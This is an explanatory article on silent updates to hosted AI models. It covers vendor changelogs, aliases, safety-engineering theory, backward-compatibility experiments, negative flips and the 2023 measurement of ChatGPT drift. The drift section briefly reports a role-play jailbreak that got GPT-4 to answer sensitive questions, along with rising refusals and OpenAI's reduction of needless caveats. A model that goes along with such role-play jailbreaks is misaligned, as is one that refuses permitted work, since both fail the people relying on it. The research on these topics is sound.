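# Silent Model Updates and Outdated Beliefs About AI Systems

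## What is a silent model update, and how does it leave people with false beliefs?

A silent model update is a change in the behaviour of a deployed AI system that its vendor does not announce to the people who rely on it, or announces in too little detail for them to adjust. Vendors such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train large language models and run them on their own servers. Other companies, called operators, send text to those servers and build the answers into products that users work or talk with. Neither operators nor users hold a copy of the model, so the vendor can retrain, replace or reconfigure it without changing anything on their side. Operators and users may then keep relying on beliefs that were true of the earlier version but not of the new one.

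Suppose an operator builds a tool that summarises customer complaints for an insurer's staff. Before launch, the operator tests the model on several hundred old letters and finds that it copies dates reliably but mixes up sums of money when a letter mentions two policies. The operator therefore adds an instruction to list each policy separately, and the insurer tells its staff to check sums against the letter but not dates. Some months later, the vendor puts a newer model behind the same name. The newer model handles sums well but sometimes omits a date when it summarises a long letter. The staff keep checking sums and trusting dates, and one day they miss a claim deadline that the summary left out.

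The insurer is hypothetical, but such replacements do happen. In 2025 a developer asked in a Google forum thread, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan*, what would happen to that model. Google had emailed customers that a later version, 05-06, would end on 19 June, and the developer's team believed it was still using 03-25. A reply explained that Google had silently redirected requests for 03-25 to 05-06 weeks earlier, so the team had been getting answers from the later version. In a later thread, *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, a paying customer noticed that the style, detail and correctness of the answers had got worse. A reply confirmed that requests for 05-06 now went to a different version too. 9to5Google (2025) reported that Google's own Gemini app also "did not signal the change" when Google updated 2.5 Pro in May 2025.

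### The layers of a deployed model

An AI system has several layers, and the vendor can change each one separately. The weights are the numbers that training sets, and they are the model in the narrow sense. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the vendor or operator places before every conversation. A router sends each message to one of several models. Serving software runs the weights on the vendor's chips, converts images into a form the model can process, picks words from the probabilities the model produces, and filters inputs and outputs. The outermost layer is the product, with its buttons, menus and usage limits.

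Two running logs, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for ChatGPT and OpenAI's *Changelog* for programmers, record changes at every layer:

- A new version of the model: in August 2026 OpenAI, in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), announced a more factual and more focused GPT-5.6 Sol for paying users, under the name it had introduced a month before.
- The system prompt: in January 2026 the company rewrote the instructions that give GPT-5.2 Instant its default personality.
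- The router: in October 2025 it began sending conversations that showed acute distress to an updated GPT-5 Instant, where the router had previously sent them to slower reasoning models.
- The serving software: in March 2026 it fixed a bug in the component that encodes images for GPT-5.4, and told developers that some answers about images might improve.
- The product: in May 2026 it removed canvas, a workspace for writing and code, from two GPT-5.5 models.

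Not every such change alters the answers. In February 2026 OpenAI changed its serving software to make GPT-5.2 run about 40% faster, and said that the weights were the same. But identical weights do not guarantee identical behaviour. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* warns that updates to the request router, the safety classifiers (filters that look for dangerous content) or the sampling logic occasionally cause minor differences in a model whose weights have not changed. Anthropic advises customers who see unexpected behaviour under an unchanged model name to suspect such an update first.

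Operators that build a developer's model into their own products may update it on a different schedule. Apple lets iPhone owners pass questions to ChatGPT through Siri, and 9to5Mac reported that those requests switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5 with the 2025 release of Apple's operating systems. When OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 Instant with GPT-5.5 Instant as ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, MacRumors' *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade* (2026) noted that it was not yet clear when Apple's version would follow. An iPhone owner who had read OpenAI's announcement would still not have known which model was answering through Siri.

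### Snapshots and aliases

Vendors offer models under snapshot names, which refer to one fixed version and usually include a date, and aliases, which the vendor can point at a new snapshot at any time. An operator who uses an alias therefore accepts future changes without knowing what they will be. Google Cloud defines its "auto-updated alias" as a name that always leads to the latest stable model, and Google promises two weeks' notice by email before it changes the version behind an alias ending in "latest". OpenAI's changelog lists new snapshots behind the alias "chat-latest" on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June and 6 August 2026, and each entry recommends another model for finished products.

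A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it refers to a fixed snapshot or can switch to a newer one. In 2025 Anthropic's *Models overview* described aliases that moved to the newest snapshot, typically within a week of its release. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, Anthropic's model names have had no date, but each refers to a single fixed snapshot. Anthropic calls it "a common misconception" that these names switch to newer snapshots. Google's 03-25 had a date in its name but pointed to a different model from the one the date indicated. Google promises only that its stable models "usually don't change".

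A switch between snapshots rarely breaks software, which makes the change easy to miss. OpenAI's *Backward compatibility* counts changes in a model's behaviour between snapshots as compatible with existing programs and tells developers to expect them. OpenAI's commitment covers the form of requests and replies, so a program written for the old snapshot will keep running and receive well-formed answers even though their content has changed.

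### Degrees of silence

Vendors release some updates without announcing them. On 6 June 2025 OpenAI reported that it was rolling back a snapshot of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. It had deployed the snapshot less than a week earlier, but the release notes have no entry for the deployment, so readers of the notes learned of the update only when OpenAI announced the rollback. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends reasoning at two of its settings. It also accidentally shortened a third, called Extended, which is meant for questions where depth and accuracy matter more. The notes first list these changes on 4 February, the day OpenAI restored Extended. For over three weeks, people who chose Extended got less reasoning than they believed.

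Other updates come with an announcement that leaves out what changed. In a note of 5 November 2024, OpenAI said only that it had updated GPT-4o mini and which groups of users were affected. In August 2024, it wrote that it would like to "tell you exactly how the model responses are different", but that measuring and describing such differences was still a research problem. Some details are therefore missing because OpenAI does not know them, and demanding fuller release notes will not fix that.

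Even a specific announcement can fail to reach people or to register with them. In May 2026, OpenAI replaced the default model in ChatGPT, which had more than 900 million weekly users, according to heise online's *OpenAI improves the ChatGPT that almost everyone uses*. OpenAI described the new model's habits in some detail, but very few of those users are likely to have read the description, and those who did had to work out for themselves what it meant for their own tasks. Similarly, the Anthropic customers who misread its dateless model names hold a false belief even though the correct information is on a public page.

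### Process models and how they go out of date

Safety engineers have a theory for accidents of this kind. Older models describe an accident as a chain of events that starts when a part breaks or a person makes a mistake. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Nancy Leveson argued that these models poorly explain accidents in which every component worked as designed. She proposed STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a control problem.

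In STAMP, a controller is a person, organisation or program that keeps a process within safe limits. It acts on the process through control actions, such as opening a valve, overriding an autopilot or sending a faulty summary back for correction. It receives information about the process through feedback, such as a gauge reading or a complaint by phone. To choose an action, the controller also needs a process model, which is its set of beliefs about how the process works, what state it is in and how that state can change. A process model can be as simple as a thermostat's, which holds little more than the current and target temperatures, or as complex as an air traffic controller's.

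Leveson points out that a person who supervises automation needs two such models, one of the process and one of the automation. The insurer's staff must understand both the complaints and the summariser. A silent update makes their knowledge of the summariser outdated without affecting their knowledge of complaints. Leveson also applies this to software that only gives advice. She rejects the argument that errors in a decision aid cannot affect safety, because the aid influences the commands that people give.

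The insurer's case shows how a correct process model can become false without any mistake by the staff. At launch, testing provides feedback, and the staff's beliefs match the tool. Then the vendor changes the model, but the staff see no sign that would lead them to revise their beliefs. Requests still succeed, and summaries appear in the usual format under the usual name. Leveson describes a similar problem at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators commanded a valve to move and received a signal that it had moved when it had not. The signal actually indicated only that power had reached the valve. A successful request to a named model likewise confirms only that some model has answered.

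The staff then act on the old beliefs. Leveson's later book, *Engineering a Safer World*, lists the forms that bad control can take: a wrong command, a missing command, a command at the wrong time, and control that stops too soon or goes on too long. The insurer now has at least two of these problems. Nobody checks the dates, and every request still includes the instruction about separate policies, which the operator wrote to fix a fault that the newer model does not have. That instruction may itself do some harm.

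The staff would eventually correct their beliefs if somebody saw the new model's errors, but they look for errors where the old model used to fail. They choose what to check based on their process model, so they have stopped making the observations that could refute it. An outdated belief about an AI tool can therefore last much longer than one about, for example, a door that now opens the other way.

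The *STPA Handbook*, a manual for the hazard analysis method that goes with STAMP, says a process model may not match reality because the controller receives wrong information, misreads or ignores correct information, receives information late or never, or needs information that does not exist. The degrees of silence fit this list fairly well. OpenAI's notice about thinking time came late. In August 2024 the necessary description did not exist. An operator who skips a clear release note ignores correct information. A model name that stays the same after a redirection is wrong information. Each problem needs a different remedy, and urging people to read release notes only helps when clear notes exist and people skip them.

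### One part changes and the others do not

Leveson uses the psychologist Jacques Leplat's term "asynchronous evolution" for cases where one part of a system changes and other parts do not make the changes that ought to go with it. The engineers of the Ariane 5 rocket gave it a different trajectory from Ariane 4's but kept the older rocket's inertial reference software, which contributed to the loss of Ariane 5 on its first flight. The case of SOHO, a solar observatory in space, is closer to a silent model update. Ground staff lost contact with it in 1998. Someone had changed how a procedure for spinning down its gyroscopes worked, and nobody told the operators, which contributed to the loss of contact.

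*Engineering a Safer World* describes a case in which the missing piece of information was small. In 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. The fighters' newer, jam-resistant radios could not communicate with the helicopters' older ones. The F-15 pilots also had the older radio technology and used it with other types of friendly aircraft. An order to use it with the helicopters too would have made communication possible.

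Vendors still have reason to update their models, because a model that stays the same can become less accurate as the world changes. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes how a diagnostic system loses accuracy when a hospital changes its record-keeping software or begins to treat a different population, which is why experts recommend regular updates. He then asks the reader to imagine a doctor who enters a patient's details and gets one diagnosis. After the system is updated, the doctor enters the same details for a second patient, whose symptoms and history match the first patient's in every relevant respect, and gets a different diagnosis. The newer diagnosis is not necessarily better, and the doctor has no way to see why it differs, which Hatherley calls update opacity.

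Hatherley adds that two copies of one system can become different when hospitals update them separately. Something similar can happen with hosted models. According to the forum reply about Gemini 03-25, customers who reached that model through Vertex, Google's service for business customers, were not redirected. For a while, two developers comparing notes on "03-25" could have been talking about different models.

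### The Boeing 737 MAX, and where the comparison stops

The 737 MAX is probably the best-known case of people controlling a machine with an incomplete process model of it. Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. To compensate, it added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). When a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the tail stabiliser to push the nose down. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and out of the short course that prepared pilots of older 737s to fly the MAX.

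On 29 October 2018 that sensor gave false readings on Lion Air Flight 610, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The pilots kept pulling it up without knowing what was pushing it down, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after a similar sensor fault, killing 157. By then Boeing had told airlines about MCAS. The Ethiopian crew cut off the electric motor that MCAS used, but could not move the stabiliser back by hand at the speed they were flying. A gap in the pilots' process model therefore explains the first crash much better than the second.

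As in a silent model update, the automation had changed, the people supervising it had not learned of the change, and their experience of the older version misled them. The cases differ in other ways. Engineers had specified MCAS, so Boeing could have described it in a page, whereas a vendor that retrains a language model may produce many small shifts in its behavior and be unable to list them. MAX pilots also knew that they were flying a new variant. An operator who calls a model by an alias gets no such cue, and a hosted model can change between one request and the next. The harm usually differs as well. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, observe that the failures of AI writing assistants can be subtle and often do no severe harm at once, which makes each error less serious than one in a cockpit but much easier to miss.

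### Which beliefs, and who holds them

A silent update can make people's beliefs about what a system can do false. In January 2025, OpenAI moved the end of GPT-4o's training data from November 2023 to June 2024 without changing the model's name. Anyone who had learned that the model had no training data from spring 2024 was now wrong. Underrating a tool in this way does little harm. It is more dangerous to believe that a system still has an ability the vendor has removed or weakened, as the customers who chose Extended thinking found.

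People decide what to check based on where they believe the system makes mistakes. As they use a model, they learn which cases it gets right and which it gets wrong, and researchers call the line between them the error boundary. Vendors seldom describe it. heise online reported that in OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-5.5 Instant produced about 52% fewer hallucinations (confident false statements) than its predecessor on critical requests in fields such as medicine, law and finance. A lawyer can conclude from this that errors have become rarer, but not which ones remain.

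Knowing in general how a system works does not always help people catch its mistakes. Rismani and colleagues had 48 people write a cover letter with an AI assistant that the researchers had rigged to offer some misspelt or ungrammatical suggestions. Some participants watched a video on how to use the assistant, and others watched one that also explained how it works. The researchers expected the second group to catch more of the planted errors, and a pilot with eight people had suggested it would. In the full experiment, that group found the assistant easier to use, tended to accept a higher rate of flawed suggestions and wrote letters with more grammatical errors. The researchers suspect that this group trusted the assistant too much. This was one small study with planted mistakes, but it is evidence against the idea that any improvement in people's understanding makes them better supervisors.

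People also form beliefs about how to instruct the system. Operators write prompts to curb the habits of one snapshot. In March 2026, OpenAI trained GPT-5.3 Instant to stop using some of its teasing phrases ("You'll never believe…"), so any instructions operators had written against those phrases lost much of their purpose. The last set of beliefs is about when the system refuses or warns. An update earlier that month reduced what OpenAI called unnecessary dead ends and caveats. Some users will have learned to treat a missing caveat as a sign that an answer was safe to rely on, and after the update it was a weaker sign.

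Users mostly hold their beliefs about an AI system as habits, which they could not easily list. Operators put theirs into prompts, test results and staff rules, which can outlast the employees who knew the reasons for them. Auditors, meaning the researchers, regulators and hired evaluators who test a system, write theirs down for other people to use. Their findings describe the version they tested, but readers tend to apply them to whatever version now has the same name. *Engineering a Safer World* argues that every level of an organisation needs a process model. The manager of an oil refinery needs one of the plant's maintenance and training, and the head of the oil company needs a broader, less detailed one. A hospital board that approves a diagnostic tool based on an audit is in much the same position as the head of the oil company. The board sees none of the tool's answers, so it would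 not learn from its ordinary work that the vendor had replaced the audited model.

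## Can a more accurate model make the people who use it perform worse?

People can do worse work with a more accurate tool if the errors it still makes are in places people have stopped checking. The insurer's staff missed a deadline after the vendor replaced their summariser, even though the new summariser may well have made fewer errors per hundred letters than the old one.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi et al., 2019) describes how a more accurate model could lead a doctor to make worse decisions. She decides who gets a costly support programme using a system that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will soon be back in hospital. After a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then deploys a version that is 98% accurate but makes new errors on elderly patients. She does not know about these errors, so she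 may make the wrong decision for some of those patients.

### An experiment with boxes

The researchers tested the idea with a web game, and *Updates in Human-AI Teams* treats the subject at greater length. Paid online workers judged whether boxes were defective. An AI adviser called Marvin recommended a label for every box. The player could accept the label or press a "compute" button, which stood for doing the work oneself and always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16. The true labels were random, so players could learn when to trust Marvin but not how to recognise a defective box.

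Marvin's errors followed a rule based on features that players could see. For example, it might err on boxes that were both blue and square. At first Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a player who accepted all of Marvin's answers would earn nothing on average, because the fines cancelled the rewards. Players made money only if they worked out the error boundary, meaning which boxes Marvin got wrong. This was easier when the boundary depended on few features and Marvin always erred within it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), a companion paper by the same team, found that the number of features in the task also affects how well people learn the boundary.

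After 75 of the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. One group of players kept the same error boundary. A second group got a compatible update, which introduced no new errors and shrank the region of existing ones, for example from all blue squares to small blue squares. A third group got an incompatible update, whose new error boundary included boxes that Marvin had previously labelled correctly.

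Compared with players whose Marvin stayed at 80%, those who got the compatible update scored higher and those who got the incompatible update scored lower, even though their Marvin had become more accurate. Scores rose while players learned the first boundary and then levelled off. A graph in Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* shows the team's performance falling after the incompatible update at round 75. Performance levelled off again once players had learned the new boundary. Hatherley argues that this recovery may take longer when users cannot see how a system's reasoning has changed.

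The payoffs made such a loss likely. For a player who knew the boundary perfectly, the extra accuracy was worth about 15 cents over the remaining 75 rounds, less than the fine for one wrong acceptance. The researchers chose heavy fines to imitate high-stakes work. An incompatible update should do less damage where a mistake costs about as much as a correct answer earns.

### Compatibility and a worked example

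Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves the old model's correct answers with a compatibility score:

compatibility = (cases both models get right) ÷ (cases the old model gets right)

The score is 1 if the new model makes no new errors, and 0 if it gets everything wrong that the old model got right. For a single user, only the cases where she trusts the model's advice matter. A vendor with many users can hardly track what each of them trusts, so the score includes every case.

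Suppose a user handles 1,000 cases and the old model gets 800 of them right. She accepts its advice on those 800 and decides the other 200 herself with 70% accuracy, getting 140 right. Together, she and the model get 940 right. The vendor then deploys a model that gets 900 right, but only 720 of the old 800, which gives a compatibility of 0.9. If she keeps her habits, she accepts 80 new errors. The new model gets 180 of the other 200 cases right, but she ignores its advice there and still gets 140. Their total falls to 860. Accepting all of the new model's advice would raise the total to 900, which is still below the original 940.

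Now suppose the vendor had instead deployed a model that keeps all 800 correct answers and adds 50. With unchanged habits the team stays at 940, because the 50 new correct answers are on cases that she decides herself. She benefits from either model's extra accuracy only after she learns the new boundary:

| Model | Advice correct | Compatibility | Team with old habits | Team after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
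| Old | 800 | – | 940 | – |
| New, incompatible | 900 | 0.9 | 860 | 970 |
| New, compatible | 850 | 1.0 | 940 | 955 |

The last column assumes that she is 70% accurate on the cases she decides herself. The incompatible model is better by 15 cases per thousand in the long run, but worse by 80 until she learns its boundary. If both boundaries take equally long to learn, she needs more than 5,000 later cases to make up the loss from every thousand she handles with old habits. If the vendor replaces its models every few months, she may not handle that many cases before the next update.

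### How well do users know the boundary?

The example assumes that the user knows the old model's error boundary exactly, so she trusts all 800 correct answers and none of the 200 wrong ones. Real users know it less well. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 75% of the AI's advice was correct. When participants overrode the advice, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Someone overriding at random would reject correct advice three times as often as wrong advice, so these participants were probably not much better than chance at choosing when to override. The experimental conditions changed how often people followed the advice but not how well they told good advice from bad.

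An incompatible update doesn't harm a user who knows nothing about the boundary. Suppose she accepts the advice on 800 cases picked at random and decides the other 200 herself. With the old model she gets 640 and 140 right, or 780 in all. With the incompatible new model she gets 720 and 140, or 860. She makes 80 more correct decisions after the update, while the expert user made 80 fewer. Most people presumably fall somewhere between these two, so an incompatible update does most harm to users who have learned the old model's weaknesses well. They may also be slow to notice. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research finding that users often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse.

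Higher accuracy does not remove the problem for an expert user. Take 1,000 of the doctor's patients, and suppose she too knows the old boundary exactly and is right about 70% of the cases she decides herself. With the 95% accurate system, she gets 985 right, 950 by accepting its advice and 35 of the remaining 50 by her own judgement. If she keeps deciding the same 50 cases herself after the update, and all 20 errors of the 98% accurate system fall among the other 950, she gets 965 right. The loss is smaller than in the first example, but 965 is still below both the 985 she got before and the 980 she would get by accepting all the new system's advice.

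### How many correct answers do updates lose?

Bansal and colleagues simulated updates in three high-stakes domains by training a first model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000. They did this with logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and with a small neural network. The table gives each model's AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is no better than guessing).

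| Prediction | Logistic regression: AUC, old → new | Compatibility | Neural network: AUC, old → new | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a convict reoffend? | 0.68 → 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Will a borrower default? | 0.72 → 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.70 → 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Will a patient die in hospital? | 0.68 → 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.71 → 0.84 | 0.76 |

All six models improved, but the updated logistic model for hospital deaths got wrong 60% of the cases its predecessor had got right. These updates were unusually drastic, because a vendor would rarely replace a model trained on 200 examples with one trained on 5,000. No people took part in these simulations, so they measure how often the new models made new errors but not how much those errors would have hurt a doctor's or a judge's performance.

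Much smaller changes also produce new errors. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random values from which training started. Both were 78.3% accurate, but on 10.4% of the test images one was right and the other was wrong. Replacing one copy with the other would therefore leave average accuracy unchanged but turn about 5.2% of the images from right to wrong. The paper calls these cases negative flips.

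Updates to language models also cause negative flips. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates within families of small open models released between 2023 and 2025. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, the new versions got between 25% and 29% of the old versions' correct answers wrong. The rate depended heavily on the task. Qwen3 got 29% of Qwen2.5's correct answers wrong on MMLU-Pro, but only 2.6% on school mathematics problems, where both models made few errors. Someone who used Qwen only for school mathematics would hardly have noticed the flips.

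If a new model's errors were unrelated to the old model's, the share of the old model's correct answers that it got wrong would equal its overall error rate. Qwen3 was wrong on about 56% of all the MMLU-Pro questions but on 29% of those the old model had answered correctly, about half the share expected from unrelated errors. The worked example assumes unrelated errors, since the new model is wrong on 10% of all cases and also on 10% of the 800 the old model got right. If it were wrong on only half as many of those 800, the expert user's team would fall from 940 to 900, a smaller but still considerable loss.

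These models are far weaker than the leading hosted models of 2026, which make fewer errors on such questions and so can lose fewer correct answers in an update. Some of the flips are also noise, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) therefore asked each model the same 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times and counted only changes too large for chance to explain easily. Average accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, but it reliably improved on 15.3% of the questions and reliably fell on 12.7%.

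The changes varied by subject. In Qwen's update, more law questions got worse than got better, although economics, physics and psychology improved. Llama 3.1 did better than Llama 3 in law and worse in physics. This matters because people can learn an error boundary by subject much more easily than question by question. A lawyer who had learned to rely on Qwen2.5 would have had a worse tool after the update, even though the average score rose. Cacioli recommends publishing the share of changed questions next to average accuracy, but a single run measures that share poorly. For the Llama pair, a single run missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes it did show were within the noise.

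### Training a model to keep old correct answers

Ordinary training ignores the previous model, so it has no reason to prefer an update that keeps the old correct answers. Bansal and colleagues change the quantity that training minimises:

new loss = L + λ × D

L is the ordinary loss, which grows as the new model gives less probability to the correct answers. D, called dissonance, is the same loss counted only on cases the old model got right. The developer chooses λ, the weight on D. At λ = 1, for example, an error on one of those cases counts twice.

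In all three domains, developers could gain some compatibility with almost no loss of accuracy, but accuracy fell more steeply as they raised λ further. The team also tried two penalties that pushed the new model to match the old model's probabilities. Both did worse because the old model's probabilities were unreliable.

This penalty worked much less well for large image classifiers. Yan and colleagues tried a penalty of the same form, which gives extra weight to images that the old model classified correctly. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, it cut negative flips only from 6.4% to 5.7% of the test images. On a collection of wildlife photographs, it raised them from 7.8% to 11.1%. The researchers explain that a weight large enough to preserve the old correct answers also makes the model memorise its training images.

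Yan and colleagues' method, focal distillation, trains the new model to reproduce the old model's scores for every possible label, with six times as much weight on images that the old model got right. It cut flips on ImageNet from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the error rate rose only from 30.3% to 30.5%. Imitating the old model had failed for Bansal and colleagues, whose old models had learned from 200 examples. Here the old model was as good as the new one, which is probably why its scores were worth copying. Yan and colleagues reduced flips further, to 1.7%, by averaging 16 models before the update and 16 after it, but that takes 16 times as much computing.

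Updates that add new categories are harder to make compatible. When the old classifier recognised 500 kinds of object and the new one had to recognise 1,000, focal distillation cut flips only from 8.1% to 7.1%. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) addresses such updates by protecting the margins by which the model scores the correct old category above the others, but warns that the model may then learn the new categories poorly. An update can also damage a model's robustness, and *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) applies the idea of negative flips to that property.

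For language models, *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) considers operators who train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to fit an open base model to their own task. When the base model changes, the operator must retrain the adapter. MUSCLE adds another round of training. Wherever the adapted new model predicts the right next word or part of a word, this training keeps it close to the ordinary new model; otherwise, the training pulls it towards the old one.

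For the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, training for compatibility cut negative flips on a test of everyday language understanding from 10.3% to 6.1% of the questions. Accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, perhaps because the result combined what both models knew. Training for compatibility therefore does not always reduce accuracy, but it did when the old model was very weak. Phi 1, a small Microsoft model, solved 3% of a set of mathematics problems, and its successor solved 30%. Training for compatibility lowered the successor's score to 27% and prevented almost no negative flips. A developer who wants to replace a bad model has little reason to preserve its behaviour.

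All these methods treat every case as equally important, but each user sees only some of the cases. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor who specialises in moles on the face, using a diagnostic system whose accuracy rises from 70% to 90% overall after an update but falls to 60% on faces. The paper's method gives extra weight to cases from the user's own history. In tests on records of students' answers, this improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by around 20% on average. The improvement was over 300% for one student, but the trade-off got slightly worse for a few others. In one of the two sets of records, the gains tended to be larger for students whose histories differed more from everyone else's. The method requires a separate model for each user or group, so it suits a hospital department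 better than a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

A vendor could also keep the old model running and send it the cases where the new one has probably flipped from right to wrong. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs of these flips, such as low confidence in the new model or a large difference between the two models' probabilities. No single sign worked best across all tasks and updates. They then sent the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model in three settings. Only one setting, a small programming test, showed a clear net gain, which was 1.8 percentage points. In the other two, the old model's errors cancelled or outweighed the flips it corrected.

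Teaching users the new boundary would avoid any loss of accuracy. Bansal and colleagues see it as a useful complement to compatible training but doubt that it is always practical. Vendors may update often, experts have little time for repeated retraining, and an update can change the boundary in ways that nobody can summarise for users. OpenAI admitted in 2024 that it could not yet describe exactly how its models' responses differed, which suggests that the last obstacle is real.

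### Tasks without a single right answer

In the box game, each answer was right or wrong, and the player accepted or rejected it whole. Much of the work people give to language models, such as summarizing, does not fit this pattern. Echterhoff and colleagues scored each summary by how many words it shared with one written by a person, and counted any drop in the score as a negative flip. When Llama 2 replaced Llama 1, the average score rose slightly, but 49% of the summaries scored lower. Their method cut that share to 41%.

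It is hard to know what those numbers mean for a reader, since a summary can score lower just for using different words, or higher while leaving out the one date that matters. The insurer's staff also judge each summary in parts, trusting the dates and checking the sums, so their error boundary falls within the summary. To see how an update would affect them, the operator would have to measure compatibility separately for dates and sums, which would require knowing which parts the staff have stopped checking.

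The compatibility score also leaves out every case that the old model got wrong, even though users may have learned to cope with those errors. Echterhoff and colleagues argue that an update should keep its mistakes consistent where it cannot correct them, because a new kind of mistake can defeat a user's workaround. On the language-understanding test, their method made the Llama models' wrong answers more consistent too. The insurer's operator had such a workaround, an instruction to list each policy separately. If the new model had still mixed up sums, but for a different reason, the instruction would have stopped helping, and the compatibility score would not have reflected the loss.

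## How much did ChatGPT's behaviour change between March and June 2023?

GPT-4 answered several kinds of question very differently in June 2023 than in March, although much of the change was in how it answered rather than in what it could work out. These findings come from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the first widely noticed measurement of behaviour drift in a chatbot. Most research on negative flips uses models that the researchers trained or downloaded, but this study tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which powered ChatGPT and many businesses' products.

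OpenAI's programming interface (API) offered March and June snapshots of each model, and the researchers sent the same questions to both. They were therefore comparing labelled versions, not detecting secret changes to a snapshot. Only operators who specified a snapshot by name could choose which one they used, while people using ChatGPT got whichever version OpenAI put there.

The researchers left the system prompt at its default and set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to a low 0.1. These are some of their results, from the revised edition of the study:

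| Task | Questions | Measure | GPT-4, March → June | GPT-3.5, March → June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | 1,000 | Correct | 84.0% → 51.1% | 49.6% → 76.2% |
| How many "happy numbers" are in this range? | 500 | Correct | 83.6% → 35.2% | 30.6% → 48.2% |
| Easy programming problems | 50 | Code works as delivered | 52% → 10% | 22% → 2% |
| Sensitive questions | 100 | Answered directly | 21% → 5% | 2% → 8% |

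(A number is happy if replacing it with the sum of its squared digits, again and again, eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1 + 0 = 1.)

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 changed in opposite directions on every task except programming, so a finding about one would have misled an operator using the other. On sensitive questions, GPT-4 refused more often and gave shorter explanations. It also became harder to trick. When the researchers added a popular jailbreak, a prompt that tells the model to play an amoral chatbot, GPT-4 answered 78% of the sensitive questions in March and 31% in June. GPT-3.5 still answered 96% in June.

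GPT-4 also answered far fewer opinion questions, going from 97.6% of 1,506 opinion-poll questions in March to 22.1% in June. GPT-3.5 still answered nearly all of them, but 27% of its answers changed. Random variation explains only a small part of that change, because the March version gave different answers to 2.8% of the questions when asked twice, and the June version to 7.0%.

On US medical licensing questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. So it went from right to wrong on between about 4% and 8% of the questions, and from wrong to right on at most 4%.

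Chen and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions. When they asked for a yes or no in square brackets, it complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, because the June version capitalised the first letter of the answer. When they told it not to say sorry or mention being an AI, compliance fell from 74% to 19%. However, GPT-4 followed simple formatting instructions about as well as before, and got worse mainly when it had to combine two of them. In a question-answering program built with LangChain, a popular toolkit, its score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. The March version had often failed to use the reply format that LangChain requires, so someone running such a program would have seen the June version as a fix.

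The researchers wanted to show that large drift can occur on simple tasks and did not try to measure how common it is. They cite ChatLog, another 2023 project, which recorded ChatGPT's answers over time and found that most shifts on common benchmarks were less than 5%.

### Why the prime-number result depends on the edition

The first edition reported a much larger fall. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March and only 2.4% in June. The test included only primes, so the right answer was always yes.

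In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2023) tested the models on 500 composite numbers, which have divisors other than 1 and themselves. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that both versions were guessing and that only the usual guess had changed.

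A few imaginary models that do almost no mathematics show how strongly the choice of test numbers affects the scores:

| Model | 500 primes | 500 random composites | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "prime" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always says "composite" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Says "composite" only if the last digit is even or 5 | 100% | about 67% | about 84% |
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | about 70% | 84.0% |
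| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

If a vendor replaced a model that always answers "prime" with one that always answers "composite", accuracy on a test made only of primes would fall from 100% to 0%. On a test with equal numbers of primes and composites, accuracy would stay at 50%, because neither model can tell the two apart.

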